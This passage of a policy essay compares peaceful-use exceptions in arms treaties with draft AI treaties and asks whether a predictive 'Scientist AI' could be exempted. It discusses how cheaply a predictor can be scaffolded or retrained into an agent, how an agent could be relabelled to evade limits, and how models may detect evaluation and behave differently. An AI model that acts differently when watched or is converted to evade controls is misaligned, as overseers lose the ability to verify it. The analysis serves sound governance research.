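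Article V of the NPT offered countries nuclear explosions as a service, for work such as blasting canals, which left them with no equipment if they lost interest. Article IV allows countries to own the equipment, so one that has an enrichment plant for reactor fuel still has the plant after it stops needing the fuel.

These comparisons support the same conclusion, but they share a weakness. In each treaty, the permission with stricter terms was also the one that fewer people wanted, or that people would soon stop wanting. Nearly every police force wants tear gas, but almost no government needs a tonne of sarin, so the limit on sarin did not affect most parties. Peaceful nuclear explosions failed commercially, and inhaler companies would soon have substitutes. Governments readily accept strict terms for things they can do without, so weak demand may explain both the strict terms and the good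 record.

This objection applies only partly to methyl bromide. Farmers had to apply for exemptions every year, and they stopped using it even though their alternatives were imperfect. Exporters still use about 3,000 tonnes a year for pre-shipment treatment, although TEAP finds that effective alternatives exist for virtually all of it.

### Distinguishability and integration

Political scientists have mostly asked why states agree to limit a technology and what monitoring they will accept. Their answers also apply to exceptions, since an exception is hard to keep narrow if nobody can monitor how it is used.

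In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four signs: whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers reach them by different routes, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can add more. Greater integration makes inspection riskier. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check one banned model also learns about the factory's other models, while an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks.

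The two properties give four combinations, each with a prediction.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear) |
| Many uses | Agreement possible with light or restricted monitoring (warships) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons) |

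To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and split some by period, which gave 29 episodes. They left out components such as microprocessors, which no agreement limits. Including them would have made the theory look better. They rate 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. A result this one-sided calls for some caution, because the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes.

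The theory works well for space. Early satellites did one job each, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, so the Outer Space Treaty could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspectors. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

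Vaynman and Volpe's theory is much worse at explaining the difference between chemical and biological weapons. They give modern chemistry and modern biotechnology identical scores, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect and biotechnology in the dead zone. The scores therefore can't explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't. The American rejection of the 2001 protocol explains at least part of that difference.

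A property of the technology also cannot explain why the same gas followed two paths under the Montreal Protocol. Distinguishability is more useful when applied to the permitted activity than to the whole technology. A tear-gas grenade looks the same in a police van and in a trench, but misuse is easier to recognise where a treaty sets a low ceiling on stocks, because any large stock is a violation whatever its stated purpose.

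### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom let rivals inspect everything because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Such access could prove that a state isn't cheating and save both sides the cost of an arms race.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will refrain from secret arming if

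[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is the incentive to cheat.

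With invented values of 3 for S, 10 for G and 0.1 for k, monitors must detect at least 22% of attempts if a period's work has a 10% chance of success, and at least 54% if the chance is 20%. A permission that lets a state do most of the work openly raises λ in this way, so a more generous permission requires better monitoring. This helps explain why an enrichment right without a ceiling puts so much strain on inspectors.

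Monitoring also has an upper limit. A state will refuse inspections that would reveal enough to make attacking it attractive. No deal is possible when one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq in the 1990s. The visits Iraq obstructed were mostly to presidential palaces and to the security organisation that had hidden its weapons work and also guarded Saddam Hussein. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

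Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed inspecting a single missile factory, with a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted one's design. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

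Coe and Vaynman's argument fits several rows of the table. Antarctica has the freest inspections and very few secrets. American officials rejected biological inspections partly to protect information about biodefence. But the model assumes that everyone knows once a state has acquired the weapon, which was untrue of the Soviet biological programme. It also explains little about drift. Japan published its whaling plans and governments report their feedstock production, so better monitoring would not have narrowed either permission.

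Vaynman co-wrote both papers, but they give different explanations for one important case. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from civilian launchers, which had grown larger while missiles had moved into silos. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed those differences. Both changes probably helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are even partly right, governments can make a permitted activity easier to recognise by choosing where and how it takes place.

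### How common weak oversight is

Permissions without inspection are not unusual. Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements since 1817, described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 of these agreements by oversight. Some have outside verification, some rely on states' own reports, and some provide only for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40%, has no oversight.

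Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The Biological Weapons Convention gets 18.8 and the Antarctic Treaty 17.4, although a party to the first hid an enormous weapons programme and the second has no known serious violation. The index probably measures the wrong thing for explaining this difference, so the similar scores are weak evidence that inspection hardly matters. The index gives higher scores to treaties with many mechanisms and independent inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty therefore ranks below the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it lets 29 governments enter any station at any time and the convention has no inspectors.

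The four highest scores in the ranking belong to three nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow and the 2015 deal with Iran, and none of the four is still in operation. Strong verification helped governments check each other's compliance but did not keep them in the agreements.

### What survives the weaknesses of the evidence

Six of the thirteen permissions stayed narrow or closed, including all four with limits set by others. If such limits made no difference, the chance of finding all four among those six would be

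(6 × 5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (13 × 12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 2%

That figure greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. Five of the thirteen rows come from the Montreal Protocol, so they are not independent. The cases are not a random sample, and anyone who classifies them knows how they turned out. Demand also distinguishes the narrow permissions from the others at least as well as limits do. The permissions that stayed narrow were those that few people wanted or that substitutes were replacing.

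Choosing famous cases also leaves out countries that simply complied. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium under Article IV and have kept enrichment at civilian levels. A table with one row per country would make the NPT look far better.

Hidden violations bias the record in the other direction. In 1978 this table would have listed no known violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, and in early 1990 it would have listed none for Iraq's nuclear programme. Violations are probably most undercounted where nobody inspects, so the comparison may understate the value of inspection. The stakes also differ, so a treaty that persuaded strawberry growers to change fumigants might not restrain a government that fears invasion.

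The best-supported conclusion about drift is that a permission tends to grow when the use remains valuable and only the user limits it. The comparison of methyl bromide's two exemptions supports this because the gas, governments and years were the same for both. The histories of feedstock and military satellites are also consistent with it. The pattern has exceptions, such as the countries that enrich uranium responsibly.

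The conclusion about cover is also sound, because it doesn't depend on statistics. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria agreed to rules that they were already breaking or later broke in secret, and tighter wording would not have stopped them. One clear case is enough to prove that a government can do this, though even many cases wouldn't show how often governments do.

The evidence doesn't show the separate effects of yearly expiry and an outside limit, because the essential-use and critical-use exemptions had both. It also doesn't show how often peaceful-use exemptions fail in general.

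### When a leaky permission is worth having

A peaceful-use permission that some states misuse may still be worthwhile if states would not have joined the treaty without it. Suppose n states joined the NPT only because of Article IV, and each would otherwise have had a chance p of building a bomb. Counting only bombs, the permission was worthwhile if n × p exceeds the number of bomb programmes that succeeded because of it. With twenty such states and a 10% chance for each, the treaty would have stopped two states from building a bomb, on average. North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb after joining, and it might have done so without the permission. Article IV looks worthwhile on these numbers, but nobody knows the true value of n.

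Some evidence suggests that the civilian nuclear industry mattered to countries whose membership was important. Vaynman and Volpe cite American records from 1967 in which West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use the IAEA to steal nuclear technology. West Germany eventually accepted inspections, partly to reassure Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

But generous terms are not always necessary to attract members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stricter limits than the NPT and about as many parties (193). Another analysis of the Uppsala data, by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), finds that the binding constraint is domestic politics, specifically whether anyone at home is willing to make sacrifices to keep the agreement. Membership can also be worth very little. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which required no inspections, and expanded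 its biological weapons programme while a party to it.

A permission can also start out generous and tighten later. For example, the parties first allowed the United States a large amount of methyl bromide. A much smaller allowance might have led it to defy the decision. The parties instead kept it inside the system and made it apply again each year until its exemptions ended.

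## The exceptions written into draft agreements to limit AI

The fullest draft of an AI treaty sets strict limits that officials can relax case by case. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025, with a commentary on each article. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

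The draft has no separate rules for AI agents. It limits how much computation developers may use to train a model, because computation is fairly easy to measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Limits on training

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
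|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless officials grant an exception |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban would start below the level of the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, since developers had already released many of them publicly.

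The lower threshold goes with a rule about hardware. Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep the chips at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The time they need for a training run is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

The chips can each perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or half that in practice, so together they would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore train modest models without oversight but would struggle to break the ban.

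Many specialised scientific programs would not need an exception. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate, AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰, one-fiftieth of the level at which monitoring begins.

### How a developer gets permission

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government must report the training code, the data and the expected size of the run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's secretariat. The draft names no techniques, so that body would decide which ones to allow.

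Article IV.4 lets the technical body grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. An exception can permit a run above 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or make approval the default for a smaller run. But each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto an exception.

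Article VIII covers research, because better methods can make AI more capable without extra computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. They would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Officials would decide whether to prohibit each restricted activity or allow it under monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

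Under Article II.2 of the AI draft, work that exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A laboratory could not defend an unauthorised run of 10²⁵ operations by proving that it wanted to cure cancer. That purpose could help only if the laboratory asked for permission first. The Chemical Weapons Convention also treats a chemical as suspect, but the owner can answer that suspicion by showing a permitted purpose and a suitable quantity.

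### A Scientist AI under the draft

The draft agreement would cover a large Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed predictor without goals of its own, if LawZero wanted to train one. The draft defines AI to include any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition or learning.

The freedom for application-specific research would probably not extend to Scientist AI, even though Article VIII.1 gives "scientific discovery" as an example. LawZero intends Scientist AI to be highly intelligent and to answer questions in any field, so developing it would almost certainly advance general cognitive capabilities. One of its proposed uses is to help researchers build more capable AI, which is one of the main things Scher and colleagues want to stop.

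LawZero could make a better argument from the definition of superintelligence. A system without goals would not plan anyone's destruction, so research on it arguably does not bring superintelligence closer, however clever the system becomes. But the definition uses the word "could", and a good enough predictor can estimate which plan would succeed, while someone else can write software to carry it out. Above the training limits, the argument fails anyway because of the presumption.

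A general predictor trained on that scale would therefore probably need an exception under Article IV.4. Nothing in the article rules one out, and LawZero could argue that using the predictor to check AI agents is similar to the safety evaluations the article mentions. But the exception applies to training runs and does not lift the research restrictions, so officials would also have to allow the research under monitoring. LawZero's new training methods would need to be on the whitelist. If LawZero adapted an existing model instead of training one from scratch, the lower limit of 10²³ operations would apply.

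LawZero is based in Canada, which would have no vote on the exception unless it joined the Executive Council. The United States or China could block the project for reasons unrelated to safety, such as denying a rival a scientific advantage.

Once granted, the exception could be quite loose. Article IV.4 sets no maximum size, expiry date or standard of evidence for deciding that an activity is safe, although the technical body would supervise the largest runs. The draft also has no specific rule about scaffolding, the software people build around an approved model. Adding scaffolding does not change the model's parameters, so it is not a training run. The research restrictions might cover new kinds of scaffolding, since the commentary includes better ways of running models among the advances to stop. But a company that connected the predictor to existing agent software would not obviously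 be doing research.

A large predictor could also become legal if governments raised the limit for everyone. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until, among other things, researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems. Finke discusses relaxing a computation limit once developers can build useful AI with provable guarantees of safety, which is roughly what LawZero hopes to offer. But a higher limit would apply to agents too, so it would erase the distinction between predictors and agents that an exception for Scientist AI is supposed to preserve.

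### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The treaty on its website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same training limits and presumption as Scher and colleagues' draft, and much of the same wording, but it has no clause exempting application-specific research.

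Its Article VIII restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models if the improvements make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts all "research into computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". The clause is this broad because banning one technique encourages people to invent another, just as listing banned chemicals encourages people to invent unlisted ones. Scher and colleagues share this concern, but their draft restricts research into other paradigms only where it would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification.

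Scientist AI learns from data, so it would probably count as machine learning and avoid the clause on other paradigms. The clause on better methods is a bigger problem, because it covers training algorithms and data preparation. LawZero could reply that its methods make a model safer without making it more capable. That argument might work for a small experiment, but it would be hard to maintain for a project that aims to build a highly intelligent system. Here too, officials could allow restricted research under monitoring instead of banning it.

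The book's treaty makes exceptions to the training limits easier to obtain. An exception needs the votes of two thirds of a 15-member council, which consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations are approved automatically if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. These rules are fairer to a country like Canada. But the United States and China may be unwilling to let other countries outvote them on AI, and neither draft could work without them.

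### Exceptions defined by what a system is like

Aguirre's exception, for what he calls "Tool AI", depends on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A Scientist AI would be general and intelligent, so its treatment would depend on how autonomous it was.

If it counted as passive, its developer would have to register it before training. Before release, national authorities would have to approve independent audits and a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. If it counted as autonomous as well, the developer would also need approval before training. Aguirre would ban any training above 10²⁷ operations until governments agreed to lift the cap. That is a thousand times Scher and colleagues' limit, but he counts more of the work, including preparing the data and training any other AI that helped. If LawZero used a language model to rewrite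 its training data, that model's training would count too.

Aguirre treats a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" tasks of many steps without much human oversight. This is a sensible precaution against scaffolding, the software that others build around a model to make it act as an agent, but it is hard to apply. He lists GPT-4 as not strongly autonomous, although programmers were building crude agents from it within weeks of its release in 2023. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. A Scientist AI might start in the lighter category and later belong in the stricter one because other people had written better scaffolding, even if the model itself had not changed.

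Finke points out a problem with capability-based limits in general: nobody has defined levels of capability in a way that would withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. A limit on computation is easier to check, but it treats a predictor and an agent of the same size alike.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill for American states, exempts narrow tools but not passive ones. It would make developers of frontier models liable for catastrophes even if they had not been careless, but it bans nothing. A catastrophe could mean 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill exempts any model built and used only for "a single, well-defined task" in a constrained setting. The exemption refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines, but the intention is clear enough.

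A general predictor would not qualify for that exemption. The bill explicitly covers models that produce predictions if they work across at least two areas of human thought, such as language and reasoning, and could cause a catastrophe. Their developer must also have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a provisional figure. Universities are exempt only if they are independent of the model's developers, so a university that trained such a predictor itself would apparently be liable.

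The bill also exempts independent companies that build someone else's model into an agent, unless they helped develop the model as frontier developers. If such a company turned a large Scientist AI into an agent and the agent caused a disaster, the bill would make the Scientist AI's developer liable but not the company, though other laws could still apply to the company. This liability would give the developer a strong reason to control who uses the Scientist AI, but it would also make releasing one risky, even if the Scientist AI had no goals.

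### The current negotiations

Governments are still discussing general principles. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the British prime minister planned to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November Burnham gave it a name, the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four "guardrails":

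- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors.

The announcement comes closest to naming a permitted use when it refers to science and medicine. That reference describes what AI should be used for but not how it should work, so it would cover an autonomous agent running drug experiments as well as a predictive model. It is not an exception, because the announcement proposes no ban that science could be exempt from. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

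Burnham's warning that AI development may soon involve little or no human work also weakens an assumption behind the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. If that has changed, a predictor trained under an exception could be more dangerous in use than their draft allows for.

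The compact will need American and Chinese support, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that shared guardrails were needed but did not describe them, and the Chinese account stressed human control. These statements are too general to show whether either government has considered which uses an agreement should permit.

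## What the precedents imply for an exception for scientific AI

A treaty that bans AI agents can safely exempt predictors only if turning a predictor into an agent takes work that other governments would notice. The NPT's permission for enriched uranium depends on a similar condition.

### From predictor to agent

In Scientist AI, the step from predictor to agent is short by design. The Predictor only estimates probabilities, and the scaffolding takes any action, choosing between options by explicit criteria that people can audit. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor in an agent, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work.

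LawZero has started on that work. Its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanied the paper, describes agentic extensions as a subject of current research. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio thinks the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He may be right, but the exempted system would then be a component of the kind of system the treaty restricts.

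Suppose a laboratory has a Predictor and wants an agent that can make a new molecule. A short program asks a language model for 50 possible next steps, asks the Predictor how likely each is to lead to the finished molecule, carries out the best one, records the result and starts again. In symbols, it chooses

next action = the action a with the highest Q(goal | situation, a)

If the job takes 20 steps, the program queries the Predictor 1,000 times, which takes about 17 minutes at one second each. The Predictor has not changed or acquired a goal, because the goal is a line in the program. But the agent's success depends on the Predictor's estimates. If they lead to a workable step 95% of the time, all 20 steps succeed 36% of the time, and at 99% this rises to 82%. Every improvement to the permitted Predictor therefore also improves the forbidden agent. LawZero's own scaffolding would check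 each action for harm, but anyone who writes their own scaffolding can leave the check out, and the safety theorem does not cover a Predictor without that check.

Developers who want a better agent usually retrain the model as well, rewarding it for completing tasks. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the computing time used at each stage of training Olmo 3, an open language model. For the larger version, training the shared base model took 1,120,912 chip-hours. Turning that base into a model that follows instructions took another 7,128, and turning it into one that reasons at length took 96,561. These figures understate the computing time needed to turn a base model into an agent, because neither model is a full agent and the base had already received some of the later kind of training.

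Other developers spent more on later training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts its cost at over 10% of the cost of pretraining. During this later training, the model practised using tools in more than 1,800 simulated environments. The American company Cursor made a coding agent, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computation used to train Composer 2 went into the original model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that part of the rest went on teaching the model more about code rather than training it to act.

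| Starting point | End point | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 4% enriched uranium | 90% enriched uranium | 66% |
| 20% enriched uranium | 90% enriched uranium | 90% |
| Olmo 3 base | Instruction-following model | 99% |
| Olmo 3 base | Reasoning model | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 after pretraining | Finished model | Under 91% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | About 25% |

By this measure, a language model that only predicts text is often about as close to the finished product as 20% enriched uranium is to bomb material. Composer 2 is the exception, and there may be more like it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a recent shift among leading companies from ever-larger pretraining to large amounts of reinforcement learning. This shift would help a treaty, because training is easier to detect when more of it remains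 to be done after pretraining.

However, retraining a small model takes little compute. The agent experiments in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) each took about three days on one machine with four chips. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a mathematics and coding run on a smaller model at about five chip-hours. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model scored 73.5% on a test of agents after training on 78 examples, while the best of four well-known models scored 45.1%. Training on so few examples can work only if the starting model already has most of the skills, but a strong predictor might have them.

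Retraining may not need an expert either. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 retrained a small base model to write code, raising its score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3% in about nine hours. This cost $4.62 in fees and up to about $30 in chip rental.

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips undeclared. Those chips would need two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If the proportions of compute were the same as Olmo's, they could turn a finished model of that size into a reasoning model in about two months, or into an instruction-following model in under five days. A treaty that monitors only large computing sites might therefore detect a group training a strong predictor but miss the same group converting a finished one into a reasoning or instruction-following model.

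The comparison with uranium has limits. Enrichment work measures the whole difference between reactor fuel and bomb material, but computation does not fully measure how far a model is from being an agent, because scaffolding can make a model more agentic with hardly any computation. Enrichment for a bomb also has a definite target of ninety per cent, whereas agency is a matter of degree, and a crude agent built in an afternoon is not equivalent to a bomb. The figures in the table are for ordinary language models, and there are none for LawZero's Predictor, which does not exist yet.

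The figures also leave out failed attempts. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and abandoned runs took 82% of the computation used to develop Olmo 3, and over 91% in every stage after pretraining. The first group to turn a new kind of predictor into a good agent would probably use more than ten times the computation of the final run, but later groups could follow its recipe if it published one.

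### Whether any language model could claim the exception

A company could say, correctly in a narrow sense, that its language model only predicts the next word. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text is not goal-directed. They said it usually becomes goal-directed when developers train it to follow instructions and please people, and that scaffolding can direct it toward a goal even without that training. The raw version of almost every chatbot, before that training, might therefore qualify as "non-agentic".

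They reply that Scientist AI models the world and not merely human language. When asked about a drug, a language model produces what a person might write, and that person could be the drug's salesman. Scientist AI would estimate whether the salesman's claim is true, and would be less likely to pick up his aims. Unlike a chatbot's training, its training would not reward it for pleasing users.

This is a good reason to think Scientist AI would be safer than a chatbot, but it gives inspectors little to test. The difference is in how developers trained the system, and it may not be visible in the finished product. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues conceded that this feature of the training is hard to certify from a system's behaviour. They suggested searching for dangerous Predictors among those that score about equally well. Such a search could disprove a claim of safety by finding many of them,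 but it could not prove the claim.

They also cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Weapons inspectors have not had this problem with equipment, because a fermenter works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, even though a government may lie about it.

Inspectors would learn more from the training records, which should show what the developer rewarded, which data it used and how it chose between versions of the model. LawZero's rules are specific enough to check against these records. For example, a developer may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor according to how their answers turned out after release. But a government willing to lie could falsify the records, and companies would object to showing them, as American drug companies objected to biological inspections.

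LawZero's short-term plan makes the boundary harder to draw. The 2025 paper proposed building the first safety checkers by adapting an existing frontier model, and training a system from scratch only later. An exemption that covered those early versions would cover models with the same origins as the products the treaty restricts.

### Three ways to write the exception

An exception could depend on what the AI is for, what it is like, or who has approved it. In short form, the clauses might read:

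- By purpose: "This agreement does not restrict AI developed or used for scientific research."
- By property: "This agreement does not restrict an AI system that has no goals and no means of acting."
- By approval: "The parties may license a named project to train a predictive system, up to a stated amount of computation and for one year, if outside reviewers find its design and scale reasonable for its stated scientific aims."

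The table shows how each clause would apply to three likely cases.

| Case | Purpose | Property | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory adds scaffolding | Allowed | Disputed | Depends on whether the licence covers scaffolding |
| A company relabels an agent | Hard to disprove | Hard to disprove | Illegal without a licence |
| A state leaves with a strong predictor | No limit on its strength | No limit on its strength | Strength limited in advance |

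**A laboratory adds scaffolding.** Suppose university researchers use a predictor to look for antibiotics and carry out its suggestions by hand. To save work, they later write software that lets the system choose experiments, order chemicals and run laboratory robots.

The purpose clause allows this because the work is still scientific research. It would also allow an agent with no predictor in it. The whaling convention had the same weakness while each government decided for itself what research required. The exception can widen without anyone acting in bad faith if the university's researchers find the agent more convenient, as American plant nurseries found it convenient to class soil fumigation as quarantine.

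Under the property clause, the answer depends on what counts as the "system". The university can say that the model still has no goals and no means of acting, and that the robots belong to a separate program. Countries with satellite antennas in Antarctica can likewise argue that the antennas only pass on data and that any military act happens elsewhere. A program that rates chess moves is only a classifier until someone connects it to software that plays the highest-rated move. The clause can only work if it covers the model and the software around it together.

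The approval clause as drafted also has a gap here, because it licenses the training of a predictor but does not cover what people build around it later. The licence should specify the permitted scaffolding and require a fresh application for any change that gives the system new ways to act.

The reviewers could then apply the test from the whaling case and ask whether the project's design is reasonable in relation to its stated aims. If a researcher could read a list of suggested experiments and order the chemicals, the project may not need a system that orders them itself. The court similarly expected Japan to show that it had considered non-lethal methods.

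The same test applies to the amount of computation. A model's errors usually fall slowly as training grows, so a modest change in the accuracy a laboratory asks for can change the computation it needs by a factor of ten. Japan's formula for the number of whales it needed was just as flexible. Reviewers should therefore ask why the laboratory chose its target, as well as check its arithmetic, before training begins. The court ruled on Japan's programme more than eight years after it started, when Japan could still stop killing whales, but an order to stop training would come too late if the model was already finished.

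Suppose a company sells a software agent that negotiates contracts for its customers, but relabels it a "research assistant" or a "prediction service".

Under the purpose clause, an inspector would have to prove that the company's research was not genuine. Iraqi officials maintained for almost four years that Al Hakam made animal feed, even to inspectors with unusually strong powers. The property clause is little better on its own, because the company can point out that its model produces only text. Outsiders may also know little about a model's origins. In the case of Composer 2, Cursor did not confirm that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5 until users spotted references to Kimi and asked, eWeek reports. Cursor broke no treaty, but a company with something to hide would have had more reason to keep quiet.

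Training an agent leaves evidence. Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated versions of real coding sessions, with the same tools as the finished product. A company that claimed to have built a pure predictor would find it hard to explain thousands of practice tasks and a record of rewards for completing them. Inspectors used similar evidence from suppliers' records to expose Al Hakam.

The approval clause makes the case simpler because the company needs a licence whatever label it chooses. The applicant bears the burden of proof, as inhaler companies did when they wanted CFCs. A company could still lie in its application or secretly run an unlicensed agent, so licensing would need to be backed by inspections. But inspectors would look for unlicensed systems, which is easier than judging whether each system has goals.

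The property clause is still useful as a licensing condition. Reviewers could refuse a licence to a project that rewards its model for results in the world, and they could check the training records for evidence of this.

A government could follow every rule while building an excellent predictor at a national laboratory, then withdraw from the treaty and keep the predictor.

None of the clauses binds a state after it leaves the treaty. North Korea left the NPT on one day's notice and then reprocessed fuel that inspectors had been monitoring. The first conversion of a predictor might take an afternoon of programming, and a longer notice period would help only if other governments could act during it.

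The clauses differ in what a state could keep if it left the treaty. The purpose and property clauses don't limit the predictor's capability, so it could be the most capable in the world. The approval clause limits the predictor's training, much as the one-tonne cap limits the Schedule 1 chemicals a state would have when it left the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yearly expiry adds little protection here, because a state that is leaving won't apply for renewal.

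A stronger safeguard would be to offer predictions as a service, as the NPT's Article V offered peaceful nuclear explosions. A few closely monitored sites could hold the predictor, and scientists elsewhere could send questions and receive probabilities. A country that left the agreement would lose access and keep only the answers it had received. The host country could still leave and keep the model, and other governments would have to trust it not to read their questions or cut them off. No country ever received an explosion under Article V, so it is an example of how to write such a promise but not evidence of whether the promise works in practice.

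### Copying and the control of chips

Limits on quantity work for uranium and sarin because nobody can copy them, but ten states can each have a full copy of the same predictor. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fit on a portable drive.

The usual reply is to control the chips, since a stolen predictor is useless without hardware to run it. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and inspectors can count the chips as they count centrifuges. Limiting chips would restrict how many agents a thief could run at once and how fast they could run.

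It would not stop the thief from running any. The MIRI draft lets people keep 16 H100s undeclared. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they would have just enough to hold a model as large as Kimi K2.5. Licensed predictors would therefore need protection against theft as well as limits on their training. A theft would add little danger, though, if the stolen predictor were no better than models that anyone can download.

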